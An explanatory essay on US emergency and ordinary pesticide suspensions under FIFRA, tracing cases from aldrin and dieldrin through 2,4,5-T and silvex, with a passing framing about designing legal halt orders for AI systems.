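# Emergency Pesticide Suspensions under US Law, from 2,4,5-T to Dinoseb, and What They Suggest for AI Halt Orders

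## How the United States licenses pesticides and takes them off the market

An emergency suspension is an order by which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately stops the sale and use of a pesticide, before the manufacturer gets a hearing. Congress created the power in 1972, when it rewrote the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the main federal law on pesticides. EPA has used it rarely: on the herbicides 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979, the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1983 and 1984, the herbicide dinoseb in 1986 and the herbicide Dacthal in 2024. FIFRA also allows an ordinary suspension, which takes effect only after a quick hearing if the manufacturer asks for one. Anyone drafting a law to halt AI systems faces the same choice of whether to allow a halt before a hearing, and the pesticide cases show how one agency has made that choice over 45 years.

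Both kinds of suspension are temporary measures for the months or years that EPA needs to end a pesticide's licence permanently. They are hard to understand without knowing how the licence works and why ending it takes so long.

### Registration

With few exceptions, no one may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. A registration is a fairly narrow licence. EPA's order against Dacthal, in the Federal Register (2024), describes it as permission to sell a product for specified uses, subject to specified instructions and precautions. The label carries those terms, and a farmer who sprays contrary to it breaks federal law.

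EPA licenses individual products, so one chemical can have many registrations. Ethylene dibromide had 122 in 1983 and dinoseb had about 300 in 1986, while Dacthal was down to three by 2024, all held by one company. Congress also defined "pesticide" by purpose, as a substance intended to kill or repel pests or to regulate plant growth. US factories made over 300 million pounds of ethylene dibromide a year in the early 1980s, and most of it went into leaded gasoline. FIFRA covered only the roughly 20 million pounds used on soil, grain and fruit.

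Fisher, Winik and colleagues (1994), in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, trace federal pesticide law back to a 1910 statute that did little more than forbid fraudulent labels. FIFRA, passed in 1947, required companies to register their products with the Department of Agriculture. But the Secretary of Agriculture could neither reject an application nor cancel a registration, and a company whose product broke the rules could still insist on a "registration under protest". In 1964 Congress gave the Secretary both powers, along with the power to suspend a registration where the public faced an imminent hazard. EPA took over the work when it was created in 1970. In 1972 Congress told EPA not to register any pesticide that caused "unreasonable adverse effects" on the environment, and gave it authority over how people use pesticides as well as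 how companies sell and label them.

### Who holds the licence, and who has to prove what

The registrant is the company that holds a pesticide's registration. Users are the farmers, foresters and spraying contractors who buy the product. They hold no registration, but a grower with no substitute for a weedkiller may lose more from a ban than the company that makes it.

Anyone adversely affected by a proposed cancellation, including users, may ask for a hearing. But a registration allows a company to sell a pesticide without requiring it to. In its 1990 Supreme Court brief in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*, the U.S. Department of Justice contrasted this with railroads and pipelines, which need permission before they stop a service. If every registrant of a pesticide gives up, users could win their hearing and still be unable to buy it. For this reason, a federal appeals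 court held in *McGill v. EPA* (1979) that users cannot force EPA to continue a hearing after the registrants have accepted cancellation. Another appeals court followed that decision ten years later in a case brought by dinoseb users.

The Justice Department, defending EPA, relied partly on a rule under which a registration lapsed every five years unless the registrant, or someone with the registrant's consent, asked to continue it. Congress replaced that rule in 1996. The department's practical point holds without the rule, but the concern on the other side also remains. Congress gave users the right to ask for a hearing partly because DDT's manufacturer had defended the big uses and given up the small ones, and a company can still drop a small market for purely commercial reasons. Growers of minor crops now have some protection. EPA normally has to wait 180 days before accepting a company's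 request to give up a registration that such growers need, and during that time the company may agree to transfer the registration to someone else, including the growers.

A company applying for a pesticide registration must show that its product will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects, and it bears this burden of proof for as long as it holds the registration. In a 1990 brief, the Justice Department put the burden "at all times" on the registrant or whoever else wants the registration continued. EPA took the same position in 2024, and both cited 1970s decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington. As with any conditional licence, the condition still applies after the government issues the licence. The rule also makes sense because companies hold much of the evidence. They run most of the studies, EPA can order them to run more, and they must report anything new they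 learn about their products' adverse effects. In principle, EPA does not have to prove that a chemical harms people, and the registrant should lose if the evidence on risks and benefits leaves the matter in doubt.

The registrant carries the burden of proof, but in practice this rule is weaker than it sounds. EPA has to open the case and state its factual grounds, and the registrant keeps selling while the two sides argue, which gives it little reason to hurry. EPA ordered a thyroid study from Dacthal's maker in 2013 and received the finished study in August 2022.

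### Cancellation

Cancellation is the full procedure for ending a pesticide's registration. Section 6 of FIFRA, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Administrative review; suspension*, sets out the steps.

Before cancelling a pesticide, EPA analyses how doing so would affect farm production and food prices. It sends that analysis, with a draft of its notice, to the Secretary of Agriculture at least 60 days before making the notice public. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and EPA must publish any comments along with its reply. A Scientific Advisory Panel also reviews the proposal. Congress added these steps in 1975 because, according to Fisher and colleagues, members thought EPA was giving too little weight to agriculture. EPA may skip the consultation and the panel if it finds that it must suspend the pesticide to prevent an imminent hazard to human health.

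EPA then sends the registrant a notice of intent to cancel, which explains its reasons, and publishes the notice. The cancellation takes effect thirty days later unless the registrant has fixed the problem or someone adversely affected has requested a hearing. Many cases end at this stage, including those of most of the 300 dinoseb registrations, for which nobody requested a hearing.

A hearing resembles a trial. The presiding officer can compel witnesses to testify and may send scientific questions to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which has 60 days to report. After the hearing closes, the EPA Administrator has up to 90 days to decide and must base the decision on substantial evidence from the hearing record. The Administrator must also consider restricting the pesticide's uses instead of cancelling it, and publish a further analysis of the effect on farming.

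Cancellation hearings usually take one to two years, according to EPA's press release on ethylene dibromide (EPA, 1983). In 2024, the agency assumed at least 18 months for Dacthal. Unless EPA suspends the registration, the pesticide can still be legally sold and used during that time.

When Congress rewrote the law in 1972, it knew that removing pesticides from the market was slow. Judge James Harvey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted the legislative record at length in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the first court review of an emergency suspension. The Senate Commerce Committee had complained that EPA took fifteen months to remove DDT, although the dates it gave, 15 January 1971 for the notice of intent to cancel and 2 June 1972 for the final order, are more than sixteen months apart. Amitrol, a weedkiller, had taken two and a half years, a mercury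 algicide fourteen months and the insecticide Mirex thirteen. The proceeding against 2,4,5-T had begun on 1 May 1970 and had only reached an advisory committee. The Senate committee accepted that a proper review was "an obvious necessity" but called such delays "needless". President Nixon had told Congress in February 1971 that the procedures were "inordinately cumbersome and time consuming".

The committee was arguing for new legislation, and nothing suggests that its five examples were a fair sample, but they do show what annoyed Congress. Oddly, the reform did not make cancellation faster. The 18 months that EPA allowed for in 2024 is longer than DDT took under the old law, and the consultation steps introduced in 1975 added to the work. The 1972 Act did give EPA a better way to act before cancellation was complete. The Commerce Committee described its amendment as allowing EPA to suspend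 a pesticide without a hearing, or after a quick one if the agency needed more information.

### Two definitions that everything else depends on

EPA may cancel a pesticide that generally causes "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and may suspend one that poses an "imminent hazard". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* gives both phrases meanings that a reader would not guess from ordinary English.

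The law defines an unreasonable adverse effect first as an "unreasonable risk to man or the environment", and to decide what is unreasonable, officials must weigh the pesticide's economic, social and environmental benefits and harms. A pesticide that makes some of the people who spray it ill may therefore keep its registration if it is valuable enough, and one that poses a modest risk may lose its registration if farmers have a cheap and safer substitute. Congress did not specify how much benefit justifies a given risk, such as how much of an onion crop a pesticide would have to save to justify a given chance of harm to a fetus.

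For pesticides that protect public health, EPA has to weigh the pesticide's risks against the health risks of going without it, such as diseases spread by insects. A pesticide's dietary risk now counts as an unreasonable adverse effect if its residues in food fail the safety standard in federal food law, and that clause contains no reference to benefits. The definition that Judge Harvey applied in 1979 had no such clause. The statement, common in older cases, that FIFRA always balances risks against benefits is therefore no longer quite right.

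An imminent hazard exists when continued use of the pesticide, during the time that cancellation would take, would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects. This is the same risk-benefit test with a time limit. As Judge Harvey put it, the official has to find that the risks appear likely to exceed the benefits while the cancellation proceedings last. (A separate clause covers unreasonable hazard to the survival of an endangered or threatened species, again without mentioning benefits.)

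Cancellation usually takes a year or two, so a harm can be legally "imminent" even if nobody expects it this month. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted roughly this reading in 1972, when it asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the "year or two" the procedure would realistically take. Under this reading, more harms qualify as imminent when cancellation takes longer.

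A suspension's short duration also limits the benefits EPA has to weigh against the risk. In 1983 the agency estimated that using ethylene dibromide as a soil fumigant was worth $40 million a year. For a permanent ban, it would have to count that loss for every future year, but for a suspension lasting one to two years, the loss is only $40 million to $80 million. The risk is also smaller over a shorter period, since fewer people come into contact with the chemical in two years than in twenty, but it may not shrink in proportion if the harm is permanent and a short exposure is enough to cause it.

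EPA can suspend a pesticide without being certain that it is harmful. The same 1972 decision described suspension as "a preliminary assessment of evidence, and probabilities", with the hard scientific questions left for the cancellation hearing. But EPA accepts that the courts expect the harm to be more likely, more immediate and more severe than cancellation would require. To suspend a pesticide before any hearing, EPA must also find an "emergency", which Congress did not define.

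### The emergency suspensions

EPA never completed the proceeding against 2,4,5-T that the Commerce Committee found unfinished in 1972. It started again in 1973, withdrew its notices in 1974, and in 1979 made 2,4,5-T one of the first two pesticides it suspended under the emergency power.

EPA issued two emergency suspensions of ethylene dibromide. *Ethylene Dibromide* (Aidala, 1984), a background paper for Congress, records that the agency suspended the chemical's use on soil in September 1983 and its use on stored grain and milling machinery in February 1984. The Congressional Research Service's *EBD and the Agriculture Community* (1984) gives 4 March as the date the second order took effect, a month after EPA announced it, which is a surprisingly long delay for an emergency order. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* also described the second order as an emergency ban.

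Judge Harvey called the 1979 orders the first of their kind. EPA (2024) described the Dacthal order as the first in almost 40 years, which implies that none came between dinoseb and Dacthal. Neither statement rules out another order between 1979 and 1986.

- **28 February 1979:** 2,4,5-T and silvex, for forestry, pasture, rights-of-way and, for silvex, several other uses.
- **30 September 1983:** ethylene dibromide, as a soil fumigant.
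- **3 February 1984:** ethylene dibromide, on stored grain and grain-milling machinery.
- **7 October 1986:** dinoseb, for all uses.
- **6 August 2024:** Dacthal, for all uses.

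## Choosing between an ordinary and an emergency suspension

Once EPA concludes that a pesticide is too dangerous to stay on sale during a cancellation case, it has to decide whether the manufacturer gets a hearing before or after the suspension. Before 1972, the government always suspended the pesticide first, and the company could then ask for a quick hearing. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld such a suspension in *Nor-Am Agricultural Products v. Hardin*, the subject of *Non-Reviewability of Emergency Suspension Powers*, a note in the Indiana Law Journal. The 1972 Act put the hearing first in ordinary cases and kept the old sequence for emergencies. The Act strengthened EPA in most respects, but on this point it gave companies more protection.

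Both routes are in section 6(c) of FIFRA, which is only four paragraphs long.

### The ordinary route

Under the first paragraph, EPA may suspend a registration when this is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard during the time that cancellation would take. It must issue a notice of intent to cancel no later than the suspension order. It must also warn the registrant beforehand, with findings on why the hazard is imminent. In an ordinary case EPA cannot suspend the registration "immediately", although the paragraph authorises it to, because the registrant must first get a chance to demand an expedited hearing.

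The second paragraph sets the timetable. The registrant has five days from receiving the notice to ask for a hearing. If it does not ask, EPA may issue the order, and no court may review it. If it does ask, the hearing must begin within five days of the request, unless the registrant and EPA agree on a later date. The hearing covers only whether an imminent hazard exists. The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence ends to send recommended findings to the EPA Administrator, who then has seven days to issue a final order. The registrant can keep selling the pesticide throughout.

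EPA's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out the details. The registrant must file its objections with its hearing request. After the evidence ends, both sides have four days to propose findings. The presiding officer shows them a draft by the eighth day and sends the recommendations and the record to the decision-maker by the tenth. The parties can object until the twelfth day, and the final order is due by the seventeenth, so the decision-maker may have only five days to read the objections. The statute gives the decision to the Administrator, but the current rules give it to the Environmental Appeals Board, EPA's internal appeals tribunal.

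Only a registrant can demand the hearing. Other people whom the suspension would harm, such as growers, can ask to join, but they must show that their evidence would substantially help to resolve the question of imminent hazard. Anyone the presiding officer turns away on that ground can still file a brief, which preserves the right to appeal.

### The emergency route

Under the third paragraph, which covers emergencies, EPA must find both an imminent hazard, as in an ordinary case, and an emergency that leaves no time to hold a hearing first. In 1979 a federal court interpreted the emergency requirement to mean that unreasonable harm would occur during the time needed for the suspension hearing, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. Blum* (1979). EPA can then issue the order before notifying the company. The Dacthal order took effect when an official signed it.

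The registrant can ask for the same hearing on the same timetable, but the ban stays in force until EPA issues a final order. This reverses each side's incentives. In an ordinary case, the company benefits from a long hearing because it can keep selling, but under an emergency order it loses sales until the hearing ends. The emergency rules also allow only the registrant and EPA to take part in the hearing, so growers who want the pesticide back and environmental groups who want it gone can only file briefs.

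If no company asks for a hearing, the two routes are nearly identical, as Judge Norris of the federal appeals court in San Francisco pointed out in a dissent that the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (1989) summarises. The ordinary suspension takes effect five days later than an emergency one would. EPA therefore gains little from declaring an emergency unless it expects a company to request a hearing.

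### The 90-day rule

Until 1996, EPA had to issue a notice of intent to cancel on or before the day it issued any suspension order, even an emergency one. It issued the notice and an emergency order against dinoseb on the same day, 7 October 1986. Section 102 of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 (Public Law 104-170) changed this rule, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. EPA can now issue an emergency order first, but the order expires if EPA does not issue the notice within 90 days. Congress did not specify whether EPA could then issue another emergency order.

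The extra time matters because EPA must consult the Secretary of Agriculture, normally for 60 days, before issuing a cancellation notice. EPA can waive the consultation for an imminent hazard to human health, but not for one that threatens only wildlife. So before 1996, a pesticide that was killing birds but not harming people could apparently have stayed on sale for weeks while EPA consulted, unless the Secretary agreed to a shorter period. Ninety days is enough for the consultation and another month of work.

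In *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal advisory body), Hornstein criticised the link between suspension and cancellation. If EPA wanted to act temporarily on new evidence, it also had to plan for a full cancellation hearing. Hornstein put the past average for such hearings at over 1,000 days, much longer than the one to two years EPA has usually quoted, which strengthens his point that the burden of cancellation could discourage EPA from starting a suspension. He wanted Congress to separate the two decisions and, in non-emergency cases, to replace the formal hearing with a written comment period followed by prompt court review. Congress later relaxed the link only for emergency orders, and only for 90 days. An ordinary suspension still needs a cancellation notice from the start, and the company can still demand a formal hearing.

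### Going to court

Whichever route EPA used, the losing side can challenge the final order in a federal court of appeals after a suspension hearing. The court has to uphold the order if "substantial evidence" in the record supports it. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Harold Leventhal (1975) quoted a definition of substantial evidence as something less than the weight of the evidence, so EPA can win even if a judge would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same record.

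Section 6(c)(4) gives companies an earlier chance to sue. This matters mainly in emergencies, because in an ordinary case EPA issues no order until the hearing is over or the company has passed it up. A registrant under an emergency order can go straight to a federal district court, but anyone else with an interest can sue only if the registrant agrees. The judge can consider only whether EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the required procedures, and can only put the order on hold until EPA makes its final decision on cancellation. The order stays in effect unless the judge does so. Judges later disagreed about whether growers could sue after the companies had asked for a hearing and then withdrawn the request.

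EPA can also reopen a suspension that has become final. An applicant needs substantial new evidence that might change the outcome and that nobody could have found earlier with reasonable effort. If the evidence qualifies, EPA holds a hearing, but the Justice Department notes that the suspension ordinarily stays in force in the meantime.

| | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|
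| What EPA must find | Imminent hazard during the time cancellation would take | Imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing first |
| Notice of intent to cancel | Before the suspension order or with it | Up to 90 days after the order |
| Notice to the company | Before the order | EPA may wait until after the order |
| When the ban starts | After five days if no registrant asks for a hearing; otherwise, with the final order | At once, and it continues during any hearing |
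| Who can demand a hearing | Registrants only | Registrants only |
| Who can take part | EPA, registrants and outsiders with useful evidence | EPA and registrants; others may file briefs |
| Court review before a hearing | None | Federal district court, for a registrant or someone with a registrant's consent |
| What that court can do | Not applicable | Stay the order if EPA acted arbitrarily or broke procedure |
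| Court review after a hearing | Federal court of appeals, which looks for substantial evidence | Same |

### How long the hearing takes

The deadlines in section 6(c) add up to 27 days: five to ask for a hearing, five to start it, ten for the recommended findings and seven for the final order. But neither the statute nor EPA's current rules limit how long the hearing can last. It follows the procedures for formal agency trials, with witnesses and cross-examination. Hornstein described it as expedited only in that it starts quickly and EPA decides quickly once the evidence is in.

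In 1975, EPA's regulations limited a suspension hearing to 40 hearing days, plus ten more if the Administrator thought them necessary, according to the agency's press release *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975). If a hearing sat five days a week, the whole process would take 83 days with 40 hearing days and 97 days with 50. The current rules for expedited hearings contain no such limit.

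EPA used ordinary suspension against the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin in 1974 and chlordane and heptachlor in 1975. The dates come from Judge Leventhal's 1975 and 1977 opinions in two cases, both named *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

| Stage | Limit in section 6(c) | Aldrin and dieldrin, 1974 | Chlordane and heptachlor, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's notice to start of hearing | 10 days | 12 days | 14 days |
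| Start of hearing to end of evidence | None | 29 days | 114 days |
| End of evidence to final order | 17 days | 19 days | 20 days |
| Total | 27 days plus the hearing | 60 days | 148 days |

The stages with deadlines took 31 days in one case and 34 in the other, close to the 27 that Congress planned for. The legal clock starts when the company receives the notice, so mail delivery may explain some of the excess. Nearly all the difference in length between the two cases came from the hearing. The length of the hearing matters when choosing between an ordinary and an emergency suspension, because the 1979 definition of an emergency requires EPA to estimate how much harm a pesticide would do while a hearing runs. That estimate would have been very different for a hearing like the one in 1974 than for one like that in 1975.

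### Aldrin and dieldrin

Aldrin and dieldrin were closely related insecticides that farmers used mainly against soil pests in corn. Shell was the only US manufacturer. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, asked EPA to suspend them in December 1970. EPA issued cancellation notices in March 1971 but refused to suspend. An appeals court told it to reconsider, and in December 1972 it refused again. The cancellation case was still going in mid-1974. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) calculated that 225 million pounds of formulated aldrin and dieldrin products had accumulated since the 1971 notice.

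On 2 August 1974 EPA Administrator Russell Train issued a notice of intent to suspend. The cancellation hearing had already lasted a year, longer than EPA had expected, and Shell was threatening to begin production for the 1975 season. EPA also had new evidence. Pathologists had re-examined slides from studies of the early 1960s, and tests using better analytical methods had found more dieldrin in food than earlier tests. A federal survey had found dieldrin residues in more than 96 percent of human fat samples in each year from 1970 to 1972.

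The suspension hearing dealt only with whether the chemicals posed a cancer risk to people. Administrative Law Judge Herbert Perlman, who was also hearing the cancellation case, recommended suspension in a 109-page decision on 20 September. Train agreed on 1 October, citing tumours in five strains of mice and a "strong probability" that the chemicals also caused cancer in rats. By the appeals court's count he had taken eight days instead of the seven allowed, but neither side complained.

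Sixty days is quick, partly because Perlman brought in nearly 11,000 pages of transcript and more than 350 exhibits from the cancellation hearing. Shell objected that this was unfair because EPA's lawyers and EDF had built their medical case at leisure, with powers to compel evidence, while Shell had to answer it in a few weeks. The complaint is reasonable in principle but weak on the facts. Shell had already called 125 witnesses in the cancellation case, and it used only eight and a half of the 12 hearing days it had for its side.

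Shell pressed hardest on another objection, that the officials arguing for cancellation had also privately urged Train to begin the suspension. Train seems to have worried about his own impartiality, since he had earlier delegated the power to issue suspension orders to his deputy, John Quarles, according to Environmental Law Reporter. But he issued this order himself. Judge Leventhal, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Shell's objection because suspension was a separate proceeding with its own legal standard, and nobody claimed that the staff had lobbied Train about the final decision in either proceeding. An agency head must be able to discuss with investigators whether to start a case. That reasoning is sensible, but it still leaves the same person to find an imminent hazard in August and judge in October whether the finding was right.

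The appeals court upheld the suspension in 1975. It accepted that Train owed less explanation because of the short deadline. The Department of Agriculture complained that he had barely discussed citrus, pineapples and other small uses, on which its witnesses had given about 2,000 pages of testimony. The court replied that a detailed study of each crop belonged in the cancellation case. It also let EPA apply its general evidence of harm to crops it had not studied separately. The court sent back the part of the order that let people sell and use existing stocks.

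Train's order let companies sell only stock they had made before 2 August, the date of the notice. After losing, Shell could not have sold anything it had made during the hearing. EPA applied a similar cut-off in the chlordane case. An ordinary suspension has no legal effect until the final order, but a cut-off like this gives a manufacturer a reason to stop production when the notice arrives. The season also helped with aldrin. Farmers would not plant corn again until spring, so an order in October probably protected people nearly as well as one in August.

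Shell and EDF both had lawyers waiting at EPA with open telephone lines, and both appealed within seconds of Train's decision, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974) describes. Anyone challenging a final order after a hearing can go to the appeals court in Washington or to the one where they live or do business, and the first court to receive an appeal decided which court would take the case. Shell wanted New Orleans, where the judges had recently struck down rules to protect farmworkers from pesticides, and EDF wanted Washington. Shell's appeal was timed at 9:18 a.m. Eastern, one minute before Train issued the decision. EPA and the Justice Department concluded that EDF had won the race to file, and the Washington court kept the case.

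### Chlordane and heptachlor

Shell also argued that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which caused cancer in mice too. Judge Leventhal answered that the government need not attack every hazard at once. EPA expected farmers to use only about 1.5 million extra pounds of heptachlor and chlordane on corn in 1975, compared with the 7.6 million pounds of aldrin they would otherwise have used. By then EPA was already trying to cancel both chemicals, and on 29 July 1975 it issued a notice of intent to suspend most of their uses.

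EPA's press release the next day overstated the order's effect by announcing that Train had "ordered an end" to their manufacture. Velsicol, the sole US manufacturer, asked for a hearing on 4 August, so the ban could not take effect until the hearing was over, almost five months later. EPA expected companies to release more than 38 million pounds of the two chemicals into the environment during the 18 months it allowed for cancellation. At a steady rate, they would have released about 10 million pounds of that during the 148 days that suspension took. The true figure was probably lower, since people use less insecticide in autumn, but the case shows that companies can keep releasing large amounts of a pesticide while its manufacturer contests an ordinary suspension.

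This time the cancellation hearings had not properly begun, so the parties had no large record to draw on. Judge Perlman again presided, and on 12 December he recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals. Train overruled him on 24 December. He thought that Perlman had required too much certainty, since suspension requires only that serious harm is probable, and that the evidence met even Perlman's stricter test. The appeals court agreed with Train in 1977. Under EPA's rules the presiding officer's findings are only a recommendation, so Train was free to overrule the judge who knew the evidence best. The court could accept this because Perlman had conceded that Train could reach the opposite conclusion on the same record.

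Velsicol and the Department of Agriculture also challenged the burden of proof. In an expedited hearing, EPA has to present an affirmative case for suspension, and the company then has to persuade the decision-maker that the pesticide should stay on sale. The challengers relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order unless another statute provides otherwise. Leventhal first answered that "burden of proof" in that Act meant only the duty to produce evidence. After Velsicol asked for a rehearing, he added that FIFRA in any case provided otherwise, because Congress had moved the burden to registrants in 1964. The Supreme Court rejected his first answer in 1994, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, so EPA's rule now rests on the second.

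Train's order was mild for one based on a finding of an imminent cancer hazard. He let production for corn continue until 1 August 1976, which gave farmers one more planting season with the chemicals. They had used about seven million pounds of them on corn in 1975. He also left several smaller uses alone, including strawberries, pineapples and fire ants, because he found that the benefits outweighed the risks for the period in question. EDF challenged both decisions and lost. The court accepted that corn growers needed time to learn to check their fields for cutworms and spray only when they found them. As in the aldrin case, it sent back only the part on existing stocks. Environmental Law Reporter's *Imminent Hazards from Pesticides* (1976) reported that, even with the exceptions, use of chlordane was expected to fall by 70 percent and use of heptachlor by 85 percent.

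### Suspension for missing data

EPA can also suspend a pesticide without finding a hazard if the company has not supplied safety data. As Fisher and colleagues explain, EPA can tell registrants at any time that it needs more data to keep a pesticide registered. Each registrant then has 90 days to show that it is taking appropriate steps to supply them. EPA may suspend the products of a company that fails to comply, while a competitor that complies can keep selling the same chemical.

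When EPA tries to suspend a pesticide as a hazard, it may have little evidence to present if the company never ran the relevant study. EPA can instead suspend for missing data, which only requires showing that the company failed to do what EPA had asked.

Hornstein thought the threat too weak to change how companies behaved. A registrant could demand a formal hearing before the suspension took effect, and EPA had to restore the registration as soon as the company delivered the data, with no further penalty. A company could therefore put off an expensive study, keep selling, and lose only the sales between the suspension and the day it complied. He proposed that Congress set a date after which EPA would automatically suspend high-priority older pesticides that still had significant gaps in their data. He also wanted EPA to be able to fine companies for late or inadequate studies. With automatic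 suspension, growers would lose a pesticide with missing studies even though it may turn out to be harmless. Hornstein's answer was that the gaps had to be within the company's control.

A dispute about whether a company has done the required work should also be quicker to settle than one about whether a chemical causes cancer. Congress relied on this in a related part of section 6, which covers registrations that EPA grants before all the data are in. If EPA moves to cancel such a registration because the company has not met its conditions, the hearing covers little beyond whether the company has met them or is making proper progress, and what happens to existing stocks. EPA must hold the hearing and decide within 75 days of the request. In the chlordane case, the parties took 114 days just to present their evidence.

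## Judging whether there is an emergency: 2,4,5-T and silvex, 1979

FIFRA does not define an emergency, so EPA had to decide what counted as one when it first used its emergency suspension power, against the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex. Foresters sprayed 2,4,5-T on logged land to kill brush and unwanted trees, and others used it on pasture and along roads, railways and power lines. Silvex was a close chemical relative that many Americans also put on their lawns. In 1979, manufacturers could not make either weedkiller without also producing a little TCDD, a dioxin that is one of the most poisonous chemicals known.

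EPA had strong evidence that TCDD harmed animal fetuses at tiny doses. Its evidence that the spraying harmed people was much weaker, and most of the argument in 1979 was about whether that evidence justified a ban before any hearing.

### The restrictions of the 1970s

Concern about 2,4,5-T grew after 1969, when newly released laboratory results showed more deformities than expected in mice and rats whose mothers had received large doses during pregnancy. On 15 April 1970, three members of the Cabinet announced the immediate suspension of liquid 2,4,5-T products for use around the home and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks (Department of the Interior, *Home Use of 2,4,5-T Suspended*, 1970). The Department of Agriculture explained that new tests with nearly pure 2,4,5-T had caused birth defects in mice but not in rats, and that there were no data on humans (USDA, 1970). The department did not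 suspend forest, pasture and rights-of-way uses, which EPA stopped nine years later.

A month later the government moved to cancel the use of 2,4,5-T on food crops, and the manufacturers contested the ban on rice. *Environmental Regulation and the Doctrine of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wagner, 1986), a law student's history of the case, describes the weakness they found in the original study. The 2,4,5-T it tested contained about 31 parts per million of TCDD, while Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer, had reduced the level in its own product to 0.1. A government laboratory repeated the study with much cleaner 2,4,5-T and still found birth defects. But in 1971 a scientific committee advised that 2,4,5-T could stay on sale if new stock contained no more than 0.1 parts per million of TCDD. EPA, which had just taken over pesticides from USDA, kept the cancellation in place anyway. Dow sued, and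 the case stalled until an appeals court ruled for EPA in 1973.

In July of that year, EPA gave notice of a hearing on every registered use of 2,4,5-T (Dominick 1973, *2,4,5-Trichlorophenoxyacetic Acid*). The agency wanted to show that TCDD was building up in people and their food, using a new technique that could detect it at parts per trillion. Its researchers could not get conclusive results from field samples, and EPA dropped the case in June 1974. Later tests found detectable TCDD in only eight of 67 samples of fat from cattle that had grazed on sprayed land.

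EPA opened another review in April 1978, under a procedure called a rebuttable presumption against registration. If a pesticide exceeded certain risk limits, EPA presumed that it should lose its registration and invited the companies to show otherwise. In the animal studies, 2,4,5-T exceeded the limits for cancer and for harm to fetuses. But EPA still lacked evidence that people were taking in enough TCDD to hurt them.

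### A letter from Alsea

That same month, eight women from the area around Alsea, a town in the forests of western Oregon, wrote to EPA. EPA Journal's *The Voices of Government* (1979) printed their letter. The women had suffered ten miscarriages between them in the spring months since 1973, in a community of fewer than 1,000 people. When they compared the dates with the spraying records of two federal agencies and two timber companies, they saw a close match. They said they were not trying to make "rash, unsubstantiated claims" and asked for help finding out whether the herbicides were responsible. They wanted Oregon to stop using the sprays until someone had proved them safe.

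A cluster like this is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence by itself, because people who notice a cluster and then look for a cause will often find something that fits. EPA's first investigation, Alsea I, began in July 1978. Investigators gave a questionnaire to nine women (the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's count, which is one more than had signed the letter) and sent the answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists. All ten concluded that the data did not show that spraying had caused the miscarriages.

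In October EPA commissioned a larger statistical study, Alsea II, from researchers at Colorado State University and the University of Miami. They delivered their final report in late January or early February 1979, and EPA issued its orders on 28 February.

### What EPA stopped

The orders stopped the sale, distribution and use of 2,4,5-T for forestry, pasture and rights-of-way, which made up about 74 percent of the 9.3 million pounds that Americans used each year. EPA stopped the same three uses of silvex, along with home and garden use, weed control in water and on ditch banks, and use on commercial and ornamental turf. EPA left 2,4,5-T available for rice and for rangeland, which it defined as sparsely populated open country with little surface water, because it thought people there were less likely to be exposed.

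According to EPA Journal, the orders would protect nearly four million people from exposure. EPA sent about 1,000 stop orders to manufacturers, formulators and large retailers. The first went to a drugstore in the same Washington complex as the agency's headquarters.

Time magazine quoted EPA's Deputy Administrator, Barbara Blum, giving three reasons for acting at once: the miscarriage study, the animal tests and the low economic cost of a short ban. In the orders, EPA also said there was not enough time to finish a suspension hearing before the spraying season began. Spraying around Alsea peaked in March, April and May.

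That was almost certainly true. EPA and the manufacturers both expected a hearing to take about three and a half months, until mid-June, and most of a year's risk fell within that period. If EPA had started an ordinary suspension on 28 February, it would have taken effect on 29 April even at the speed of the aldrin case, and on 26 July at the speed of the chlordane case.

But the same spraying had gone on every spring for years. In February 1979 only EPA's information was new, and the agency had some control over when it arrived. EPA commissioned Alsea II six months after the women's letter and received the results a few weeks before the spraying season. An earlier start might have left time for outside scientists to check the study, or even for a hearing.

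### The animal evidence

EPA relied most on two studies of TCDD. Schantz and colleagues had found harm to monkey fetuses at 0.002 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. Dow had just finished a study of rats at 0.001 micrograms per kilogram per day, the lowest dose it tried, and in some generations more pups were born dead or died within three weeks. Since even the lowest dose did harm, nobody had established a "no-effect level", a dose below which TCDD was safe. Dow conceded in court that TCDD was extremely toxic to the fetuses of certain animals.

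Such low doses also undermined some earlier evidence that clean 2,4,5-T was safe. In the Federal Register (1978), EPA described a study in which rats received at least 25 milligrams per kilogram a day of 2,4,5-T that contained "no TCDD". But the chemists could not detect TCDD below 0.5 parts per million, so even at 25 milligrams the rats could have received up to 0.0125 micrograms of TCDD per kilogram a day, more than ten times the dose in Dow's study. The comparison is rough, because those rats received 2,4,5-T for only ten days of pregnancy.

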